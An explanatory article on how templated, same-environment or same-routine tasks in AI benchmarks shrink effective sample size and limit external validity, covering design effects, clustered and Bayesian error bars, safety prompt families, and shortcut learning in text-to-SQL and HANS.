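# Structural Homogeneity in AI Benchmarks and the External Validity of Their Results

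## What a benchmark score samples and the ways its tasks can be alike

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, bugs to fix in open-source software, or errands on a copy of a shopping website. A *suite* is all the tasks whose results go into one score. Developers publish suite scores when they release a model, and readers use them to judge what the model can do.

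Benchmark suites are often less varied than their size suggests. Several hundred tasks may come from a few dozen templates, use a handful of code repositories, or be solvable with the same short routine. *Structural homogeneity* is the degree to which a suite's tasks share templates, environments or solution patterns. It matters because people mostly want to know how a system will do on other work, and similar tasks can be a poor guide to that, even when there are many of them.

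### A score as an estimate from a sample

Benchmarking began as a way to choose computers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 1962 reports that compared machines on prototype tasks for prospective buyers. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a related scheme for speech recognition and machine translation, with public training data, competing teams and a referee who scored every entry. Those tests resembled work that somebody wanted done. Raji and colleagues object to the later practice of treating scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a collection of language exercises, as measures of vision or language understanding in general. The tasks had not been chosen systematically for that purpose and looked more like "samples of convenience", assembled from what the builders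 had available.

Treating a suite as a sample requires specifying its *target population*, the range of tasks or situations about which a person wants to make a claim. This range can be narrow or very wide. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the suite, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. The evidence can therefore show a reliable difference between two models on the fixed questions without showing one on the wider universe.

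*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes several inferences that can be drawn from a benchmark score. The narrowest is about performance on fresh data of the same kind. It is justified if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. A broader inference is about performance on other benchmarks for the same task, and it requires that scores hold up when the data and the exact problem change. A still broader one is about the task itself, such as image classification in general, and it requires an argument that the benchmark captures what matters about the task. Homogeneity can weaken all of these inferences. Twenty problems from one template are not twenty independent draws, and success on them doesn't show whether the system can do anything else. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that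 weaker conditions may be enough for some purposes, so some similarity among test items need not invalidate the inference.

Adding more tasks of the same kind to a benchmark will not necessarily clarify what its score measures. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) considers success on a test of legal questions. That success could reflect general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or a knack for patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three interpretations may fit the results on every item in the test, and may also fit the results on further items written under the same narrow rule. They may differ only when a lawyer asks for a cited memo that needs live research. The same result can be good evidence about new items from a template and weak evidence about open-ended professional work, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark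 valid without saying which claim the score is meant to support.

A benchmark result can lack external validity or construct validity. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for tasks, settings and users outside the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks evaluators to state the population, task, organisation and AI system that they expect a finding to cover, and what further evidence they would need to extend it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait that its users say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics but want much more clarity from anyone who treats it as a measure of logical reasoning. Researchers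 differ on how the two terms relate. Raji and colleagues treat construct validity as one kind of external validity problem, while Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, keep the two apart.

### Three levels of likeness

The easiest similarity to spot is a shared *template*, a fixed form that test builders fill in with different names, numbers or other details to make many tasks. For example, a test builder might write a problem about how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 trays with 8 rolls each and selling 50. Changing the baker to a florist who fills 15 buckets with 6 roses each and sells 40 produces a second task, but anyone who solved the first by multiplying and subtracting will solve the second the same way.

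A suite can generate many tasks from a few templates. *WebArena* (2023), a suite of browser tasks on self-hosted websites, has 812 tasks from 241 templates. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar suite, WorkArena, as having 19,912 task instances from 33 templates, or about 600 per template. Each of the 300 tasks in *WebArena-Pro* has its own template, to make the suite more diverse. Template counts are a crude measure of similarity, though. A shared template suggests that two tasks are alike, but *WebArena* points out that they can still require quite different sequences of actions.

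An *environment* is the setting in which a system carries out a task, such as a code repository, a website or a simulated company. Tasks can share an environment even when their wording is entirely different. In SWE-bench Verified, a system must resolve 500 real issues in Python software, most of them bugs, each with its own description and fix. The issues come from only twelve repositories, and Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half come from one, the web framework Django. A system familiar with Django's code has an advantage on all of those tasks.

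A *solution pattern* is a sequence of steps or a rule that solves many tasks in a suite, and it is the hardest of these to see from a list of tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated customers differ in what they bought, what they want and their mood, but much of the work is looking up a record, checking the company's policy, and then issuing a refund or making some other change. The policies can still be difficult to apply (an agent may not change a basic economy flight, but may cancel it and book another), and in 2024 the model GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

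Varying the subject matter does not prevent this. *BenchScope* (2026) used results from 153 models on the BigCodeBench suite to estimate how many independent signals a set of coding tasks provides. A hundred tasks that all used pandas, a data-analysis library, provided about 18, and a hundred tasks spread over seven libraries provided about 19. The hundred tasks with the most similar pass and fail records provided only about 10. *BenchScope* contrasts this suite with SWE-bench, whose tasks follow one routine (read the report, find the code, edit, test) and whose results correlate more strongly. The shared routine is a plausible explanation for the stronger correlation, but the experiment above cannot confirm it because it chose similar tasks by their results, not by the steps they require.

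A suite can be varied at one level and homogeneous at another. Kerboua and colleagues use 300 templates but only 20 web applications, so each application hosts at least 15 tasks on average. The retail tasks of Yao and colleagues share a database and a policy document as well as a routine. Shared source material can also make tasks alike. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can sort scattered records into a hierarchy, contains 150 tasks from three public sources, and every task in one family draws on the same three parent issues. The paper acknowledges that the tasks are not independent samples and that scores may not transfer to other sources.

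### Contamination, faulty grading and easy tasks

Homogeneity is easy to confuse with three other faults. *Contamination* means that test tasks or their answers are in a model's training data. Faulty grading means that the scoring rule rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work. Low difficulty means that most systems pass most tasks, so scores bunch near the top. A benchmark can be homogeneous without any of these faults, for example if its problems are secret, well graded and very hard but all come from a single template. It can also have one of these faults without being homogeneous, for example if it consists of a thousand unrelated exam questions that have all leaked.

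SWE-bench Verified had all of these faults. According to Brand and Denain, annotators estimated that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. OpenAI released the suite in 2024 and explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it would stop reporting scores on it. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

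The 59.4% is a share of a hard subset, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, after inspecting 40 of the tasks that all five leading entries failed. The later audit probably deserves more weight because it covered more problems and assigned at least six engineers to each.

Contamination tends to raise a score, while over-strict tests tend to lower it. Homogeneity can magnify either effect, because one piece of remembered knowledge or one bad grading habit may affect many tasks. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests required a parameter that the description left out. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Knowledge of Django's release history could help with nearly half the suite. Replacing leaked bugs with new ones from the same twelve repositories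 would address the leak but leave the homogeneity unchanged. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can separate real improvement from contamination or faulty items from the total score alone, and they want evaluators to release results for each item.

### Why likeness alone does not inflate a score

A homogeneous suite can give a score that is too high, too low or about right. Suppose a system solves 90% of type A tasks and 40% of type B tasks. On a suite that is 90% type A and 10% type B, it scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. If only 40% of real use is type A, the system succeeds on 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% of real tasks, so the score is 25 points too high. If the mixes are swapped, so that the suite is 40% type A and real use is 90% type A, the system scores 60% but succeeds on 85% of real tasks, and the score is 25 points too low.

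With two types of task, the gap between the suite score and real performance is

(share of A in the suite − share of A in use) × (success rate on A − success rate on B),

which in the first case is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 points. The gap is zero whenever the mixes match, however alike the tasks are. A company that wants an agent for refunds and nothing else can reasonably test it on refunds. The gap is also zero for a system that does equally well on both types, and this means that the mix can change a ranking. A second system that solves 70% of each type loses to the first on the original suite, 70% to 85%, and beats it in real use, 70% to 60%.

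A homogeneous suite can mislead in two ways, apart from the extra random error that clustered tasks bring. The first is that its mix of tasks can differ from the target's. Anyone who knows the target's mix can correct for this by reweighting the results, provided the suite contains enough type B tasks to estimate the success rate on them. If it contains none, reweighting won't help.

The other is tuning to the suite's own structure. Suppose developers exploit a quirk of the template to raise the first system's success on the suite's type A tasks to 98%, while its success on type A tasks in real use stays at 90%. The suite score rises to 92% and real performance remains at 60%. Reweighting to the true mix now gives 63%, which is still too high, because the type A tasks in the suite no longer represent type A tasks elsewhere. Homogeneity makes this sort of tuning easier, since one trick works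 on many tasks.

Developers can tune their methods to a benchmark without acting in bad faith. Bean and colleagues point out that when a whole field spends years trying to improve on one benchmark, the techniques it develops will suit that benchmark in particular. Brand and Denain worry similarly about scaffolds, the software that supplies a model with tools and prompts. A good scaffold can raise performance on SWE-bench Verified by up to 20%, but one that developers have optimised for the suite may not do as well on other code. Researchers look for such effects mainly by altering existing tasks or writing new ones that developers have not seen.

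### How benchmark builders choose their tasks

Whether a suite's mix of tasks resembles its target depends on how the builders picked the tasks. Bean and colleagues examined this as part of a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then decided which to include and answered a fixed set of questions about each. On 46 papers that were reviewed twice, agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the review's percentages are approximate. Because the reviewers did not count templates, environments or solution patterns, their figures show how carefully the builders sampled tasks but give little direct evidence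 of how homogeneous the resulting suites are.

Random sampling from a defined task space fits the statistical theory best, but it was uncommon. Only 17.1% of benchmarks used it at least in part, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Builders more often chose items deliberately to cover a task space (55.2%, at least in part) or kept the items that met a stated rule (46.2%). According to the review's results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied exclusively on convenience sampling, which takes whatever data are readily available, and another 27.0% used it in part. That is 39.3% in total, but the review's recommendations include only the 27.0% figure.

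More than a third of the benchmarks also reused at least some existing material, though the reported figures are inconsistent. The results section says that 42.6% took data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources, while the recommendations give 38.2% for previous benchmarks and human exams combined. Reused material carries over patterns that served another purpose. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on those questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

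Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. The rest lacked even the simplest error bar, which treats every task as an independent draw.

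## Why many similar tasks count as few

The simplest error bar uses only the score and the number of tasks. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of 3.5 points either way. The formula assumes that results are independent, meaning that a system's result on one task doesn't help predict its result on the next. Tasks from the same template usually violate that assumption.

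### How correlation shrinks a sample

Suppose a test builder writes 25 versions of the problem about a baker's trays of rolls. If a system always solves either all 25 or none, 24 of them add no information. If success on one version does not help predict success on the others, each version adds as much information as an unrelated task would. Most groups of similar tasks fall between these extremes. A group of tasks with a common source, such as one template, is a *cluster*. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. It is 0 if results differ no more between templates than chance would produce, and 1 if the system solves either all or none of the tasks from each template.

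The loss of information follows from how averages vary. The variance of an average of m results is 1/m² times the sum of all their variances and covariances. There are m variances, each equal to σ². There are also m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different tasks. These are zero for independent tasks and ρσ² for tasks with correlation ρ. Adding everything up and dividing by m² gives

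variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent tasks, and the bracket is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. It also applies to a suite of many independent clusters of m tasks each. If the clusters differ in size, using their average size for m gives a reasonable approximation, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Dividing the number of tasks n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise estimate.

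Suppose a system scores 80% on a suite of 500 tasks built from 20 templates, with 25 tasks each, and the correlation between results on tasks from the same template (ρ) is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the effective sample size is 500/8.2, or about 61. The 95% margin of error grows by the square root of 8.2, from 3.5 points to about 10. A rival system that scores 86% looks clearly better with a margin of 3.5 points, but with a margin of 10 the difference may well be due to chance.

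Generating more tasks from the same 20 templates hardly helps:

| Tasks per template | Total tasks | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 17.5 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2.2 | 45 | 11.6 points |
| 25 | 500 | 8.2 | 61 | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | 30.7 | 65 | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 300.7 | 67 | 9.6 points |

The effective size can never exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, here 20/0.3, or about 67. As m, the number of tasks per template, grows, the design effect grows almost in proportion and cancels the gain from the extra tasks. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the inverse formula, in which matching the precision of n₀ independent results takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) results from one cluster. This number grows without bound as n₀ approaches 1/ρ. At the same ρ, 500 tasks from 100 templates,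 five each, would have an effective size of about 227, so adding templates increases the effective size much more than adding tasks to existing templates.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and measured values vary a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. It found ρ = 0.258, which reduces the 2,400 answers to an effective sample size of 407. Templated questions can be far more alike. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated the 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance in *DiagnosticIQ* from 118 rules written by experts. They measured ρ at between 0.87 and 0.91, so the effective sample size was about 130, barely more than the number of rules. The margin of error rose from about 1.2 points to about 7.5, too wide to separate the top three models, which scored within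 a point of one another.

### Clustered standard errors

The design effect needs an estimate of ρ and is only approximate when clusters differ in size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a method from the social sciences that works directly from the results. Miller, like NIST, treats a suite as a sample, and where questions come in groups, the groups are the independent draws. The clustered standard error is then

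SE² (clustered) = SE² (naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ is the score on task i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks in the same cluster. If a system does better than average on both tasks in a pair, or worse than average on both, the product is positive and the error grows. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the naive error stands. If every cluster succeeds or fails as a whole, each one counts as a single observation.

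Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three suites. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column of the table below gives the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Suite | Questions | Clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
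| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of its effective size. RACE-H loses little effective size because it has only three or four questions per passage and results within a passage are weakly correlated. For MGSM, the ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, close to the value in the worked example.

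To compare two models that attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and computing the clustered error of these differences. Much of the variation between clusters then cancels, because a hard passage is usually hard for both models. *Who Gets Named* warns that applying the ordinary design effect here would correct in the wrong direction, since sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise.

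The differences can also be clustered, though, if one model is especially good at certain kinds of task. Miller gives an example with two invented models that differ by 2.7 points on MGSM. Accounting for clustering, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.1 to +0.7 points, so the models might be equal. Ignoring clustering would give an interval of roughly −4.7 to −0.7 and suggest a real gap.

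*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a case from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to distinguish the fourth-ranked model from the fifth. Accounting for clustering by subject raises that number to 13,621, more than the exam contains. It also raises the number of neighbouring pairs among the top ten models that the exam cannot distinguish, from four of nine to six. The implied correlation within subjects (ρ) for the fourth and fifth models is under 0.04, so even a small correlation matters when clusters are this large. However, 14 subjects is a very small number for estimating ρ.

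### Why the correction fails with few clusters

A clustered standard error uses the clusters in a suite to estimate how much clusters vary, so its reliability depends on how many there are. In the extreme case of a suite with one template, the suite's average is also the template's average, so the deviations from it sum to zero. Miller's formula then gives a standard error of almost exactly zero, even though this design is the least informative.

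The problem is milder with a handful of templates, but it remains. The formula measures each template's distance from the suite's average, which is closer to the templates than the true average is, so it understates the spread. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for so few observations. If the templates are of equal size and their average scores follow a bell curve, the correct margin is about 10% wider than the clustered formula suggests for 20 templates, and nearly 60% wider for five. The error is worse for scores near 0% or 100%, which don't follow a bell curve.

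*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule of thumb from economics that about 50 clusters are needed. It adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. The 20-template suite above and SWE-bench Verified, which has twelve repositories, both have fewer clusters than the rule recommends.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods by simulation. Both the naive and the clustered error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. For each simulated system, the researchers drew a true overall success rate, then a separate success rate for each cluster, scattered around the overall one, and then the individual results. They used 100 true rates and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of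 four sizes, from 3 to 100 tasks. Because they knew the true rate, they could count how often each kind of interval contained it.

In the small datasets, neither the naive nor the clustered intervals contained the truth as often as they should have. (Independence alone doesn't rescue small samples: with 100 independent tasks, nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the truth 92.5% of the time.) Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every size. It works as follows:

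1. Draw many candidate pairs of numbers, where one is the overall success rate and the other sets how much clusters differ.
2. For each pair, calculate how probable the observed number of successes in every cluster would be.
3. Resample the candidates in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Take the middle 95% of the overall success rates that remain.

With few clusters, it is hard to tell how much clusters differ from one another, and the interval widens to reflect this uncertainty. The clustered standard error instead uses a single estimate of how much they differ.

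The simulations favoured the Bayesian method because they drew data from the same distributions it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and found that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than CLT-based ones and often did better. Tasks within each simulated cluster were also strongly correlated, with a typical ρ of about 0.6, so the standard methods may fail less severely on suites whose tasks are less alike. The Bayesian interval still seems the safer choice for a suite with one or two dozen templates, and it takes very little computation.

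### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 Herbert Clark described the same problem in psychology and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, recruits participants, and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results are sound for the words tested, and adding participants would make both look stronger. But neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, because each experimenter sampled people carefully but treated a small sample of words as the whole language.

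In a templated suite, the templates correspond to the words and the instances to the participants. A *fixed effect* is a factor whose values in the experiment are the only ones of interest, and a *random effect* is one whose values are a sample from a larger set. Whether the templates are a fixed or random effect depends on the claim. A claim might concern only the 20 templates in the worked example, perhaps because a company's forms come in exactly those 20 types. Variation between templates then does not contribute to the error, and the 95% margin is about 2.9 points, smaller than the naive margin of 3.5. For a claim about new templates from the same source, the margin is about 10 points, so the naive margin is too small.

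Ball and colleagues showed that a neglected factor can have a large effect. They asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches, using 500 lists for each version of the question. On lists of 20 items, it was right 48.2% of the time. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76.2%. When they kept the original wording but replaced the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%. The naive margin of error on the first figure is 4.4 points. Testing thousands more lists of fruit would have shrunk that margin without showing that moving the list could change the result by 28 points. GPT-4 is long out of date and these figures are weak evidence of how well current models count, but it would be a mistake with any model to assume that the margin covers other versions of the question.

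A design effect cannot correct an experiment that uses only one wording, because a single cluster gives no information about how clusters vary. Researchers have to sample several wordings. Psychologists then usually fit a statistical model that treats both the items and the participants as random samples. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides code that adapts this method to language models, with separate model sessions in place of participants.

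### Safety tests made from prompt families

Safety tests often consist of prompts that try to draw harmful output from a model, and many of these prompts are variations on a few known attacks. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts (the number in the widely used AdvBench suite), its true rate of harm on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that prompts from templates and paraphrase families don't justify such a strong claim. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation within families (ρ = 0.1), the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one.

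A model that gives harmful output on 1% of prompts would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure only about 0.5% of the time. If the prompts came in families of 25 with ρ = 0.1, substituting the effective sample size of 153 would raise that chance to about 21%. Kaur cautions that this substitution is only a rough guide for rare events, and recommends a beta-binomial model, the same kind that Bowyer and colleagues use. That model gives about 8%. The substitution overstates the problem here, but the model being tested is still some fourteen times more likely to show no failures than it would be if the prompts were independent.

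Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a plain refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. The share of responses that are harmful, which matters most to users, is therefore unknown. Similarly, a hundred messages from a human attacker who adapts each one to the last reply count as one trial.

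Often nobody has recorded which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) groups prompts by similarity of meaning and estimates the number of groups from the data. The paper applies this method to four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes models for security weaknesses, and finds that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. These figures count each group as one sample, which assumes that a model is equally vulnerable to every prompt in a group.

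Some of their corrected intervals are narrower than the naive ones. On one set of attacks, the correction moved the estimate for the model Mamba-2.8B from 0.31 (interval 0.22 to 0.40) to 0.26 (interval 0.24 to 0.28). The method averages over the groups it finds and makes no allowance for groups missing from the test. Its intervals therefore describe a model's vulnerability only to the families of attack in the test, and an interval that also covered new families would need to be wider.

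### What reweighting does to rankings

Correlated tasks also affect which model ranks first. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) studied results from 8 to 14 models on each of four suites: ANLI (logical relations between sentences), HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA (common sense), and CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries). They first tested whether the models tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts by shuffling each model's results across prompts and comparing the real results with the shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps each model's overall score but breaks any link between prompts. The real results fell into much clearer groups on every suite except CNN/Daily Mail, where the difference was small.

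This is weaker evidence of clustering than it may seem, because shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. Unrelated prompts, even independently drawn ones, will show the same pattern if some are easy for every model and others are hard for every model.

Ailem and colleagues then changed how much each prompt counted. Some schemes kept only the most typical prompt from each group, and others gave more or less weight to prompts that were unlike the rest of their group. Models moved by as many as five places in the rankings. With 100,000 sets of random weights, a model's score could change by up to 10% on three of the suites and up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the weightings, while reversals almost never happened on CNN/Daily Mail.

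The random weights reveal less about homogeneity than the group-based ones. Drawing weights this way is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for estimating ordinary sampling error that treats tasks as independent. On a suite of 1,200 tasks, the most extreme of 100,000 draws should land about 6 points from the original score even if no two tasks are related. The ANLI result therefore mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. The group-based schemes test the effect of similar tasks more directly, although keeping one prompt per group also leaves a smaller, noisier suite.

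The study's most useful finding may be that, on ANLI, prompts tended to produce similar results when people had given similar explanations of why a model got them wrong, for example that it had failed to add up some losses. Similar wording was not associated with similar results. Grouping tasks by template or text could therefore miss these correlations and make the error bar too narrow.

### A wider margin around the wrong number

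These corrections estimate how much a score might have differed if the builders had drawn other clusters from the same source, but they don't test whether that source represents real use. The system described earlier scores 85% on a suite dominated by one type of task but succeeds on 60% of tasks in real use. Accounting for clustering might widen the margin of error around 85% from 3 points to 9, and the interval would still exclude 60%. If the builders then added hundreds of new templates in the same proportions, the interval would narrow around 85%.

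Kaur argues that a clean safety result on prompts from one distribution puts no upper limit on the rate of harm under another, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. Kaur compared two similar safety suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. Average similarity, measured by shared words, was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Safety suites are supposed to differ from everyday requests, so the gap doesn't show that they are poor models of real attacks. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

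## Tasks that share a solution pattern

A system might solve all 25 versions of the baker problem with a rule that doesn't work on other problems, and a wider error bar doesn't correct for that. For example, it might multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third without working out what happens in the story. That rule would fail if the baker bought 50 more rolls instead of selling 50.

A *shortcut rule* like this usually begins with a regularity that dataset builders leave in by accident. Training rewards any rule that produces right answers, so a model that learns a simple rule fitting most examples has little pressure to learn the harder ability. Tuning to the suite can add to the effect. If the test tasks share the regularity, the shortcut raises the score, and the failures appear only on tasks that lack the regularity.

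Gevers and colleagues collect several examples from language processing. On many paraphrase datasets, a system could inflate its score by repeating the input. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, models could get some answers right without seeing the first sentence. The two cases below are older, but there is unusually good evidence about what the systems had learned.

### Old queries with new names

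*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Researchers usually divided their data by question, so no question-query pair appeared in both the training and test sets. But many questions need the same query with different names in it. The queries for "Who teaches Biology 101?" and "Who is the lecturer for Physics 200?" differ only in the course. Advising, a dataset of students' questions about university courses, had 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries when names were ignored.

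Finegan-Dollak and colleagues tested how well a system could perform by exploiting this repetition alone. Their system collected query templates from the training data, then predicted which template fit each test question and which words from the question belonged in the gaps. It could never produce a query whose template it had not seen. It scored 80% on Advising, compared with 70% for the best ordinary neural system.

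They then divided the data by query instead, so that all the questions that shared a query went into the same training, development or test set. The template-filling system necessarily scored zero on this *query split*. The table compares it with a neural network that could compose new queries and copy names out of the question.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template-filling system, question split | Neural network, question split | Neural network, query split |
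|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% | 100% | 4% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46% | 51% | 32% |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52% | 59% | 5% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0% | 81% | 74% |

The Academic dataset has almost one query per question, so the two ways of splitting it are nearly the same, and the network lost only seven points.

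Part of the drop elsewhere could mean only that new queries are harder than familiar ones, but the network's mistakes help to separate this explanation from template learning. On the Advising query split, 675 of its 705 answers matched another query in the dataset except for the names, as one would expect from a system that had learned templates. On ATIS only 68 of 347 answers did, so the network more often assembled something new, and it was right about a third of the time. The same design seems to have learned mostly templates from Advising and some real composition from ATIS.

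Later systems showed similar drops. In *Compositional Generalisation with Structured Reordering and Fertility Layers* (2022), a standard neural model scored 78.5% on an ordinary split of GeoQuery and 46.0% on a split by template, with queries written in a simpler language than SQL. *Exploring the Compositional Generalization in Context Dependent Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023) reports average losses of 39.3 and 33.6 points on two conversational datasets when the test questions combined familiar parts in new ways.

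Dependence on templates is harder to judge in large language models. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the query splits. With one worked example in the prompt, the model scored 42.3% on GeoQuery and 0.3% on Advising. The failure on Advising is poor evidence of dependence on templates, because the study has no question-split scores for comparison. GPT-3.5 had no training specific to these datasets, so it may have failed because the database conventions were unfamiliar. The result is also weak evidence about models released three years later.

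The query split still allows queries with the same structure to appear in both training and test data, because it treats queries as different if they use different tables or columns. A system can train on a query about rivers in Florida and be tested on one with the same structure about cities in Alabama. GeoQuery's 246 distinct queries reduce to 98 patterns if one also ignores table and column names. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) prevents this overlap by masking those names before splitting the data. How difficult the test is therefore depends on how broadly its builders define a template.

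### Word overlap and the HANS test

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise *entails* the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) that models were relying on a crude rule of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For the premise "The tired lawyer thanked the pilot", the rule gives the right answer if the hypothesis is "The lawyer thanked the pilot" but the wrong one if it is "The pilot thanked the lawyer".

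The main training set, MNLI, favored this rule. Among its 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could classify those pairs correctly by adding a second crude rule about negation and keeping the first.

They built a test called HANS to detect models that did this. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. For each rule, they wrote five templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. A model that follows the rules should score near 100% on the pairs where they give the right answer and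 near 0% on the rest, while guessing would give 50% on both.

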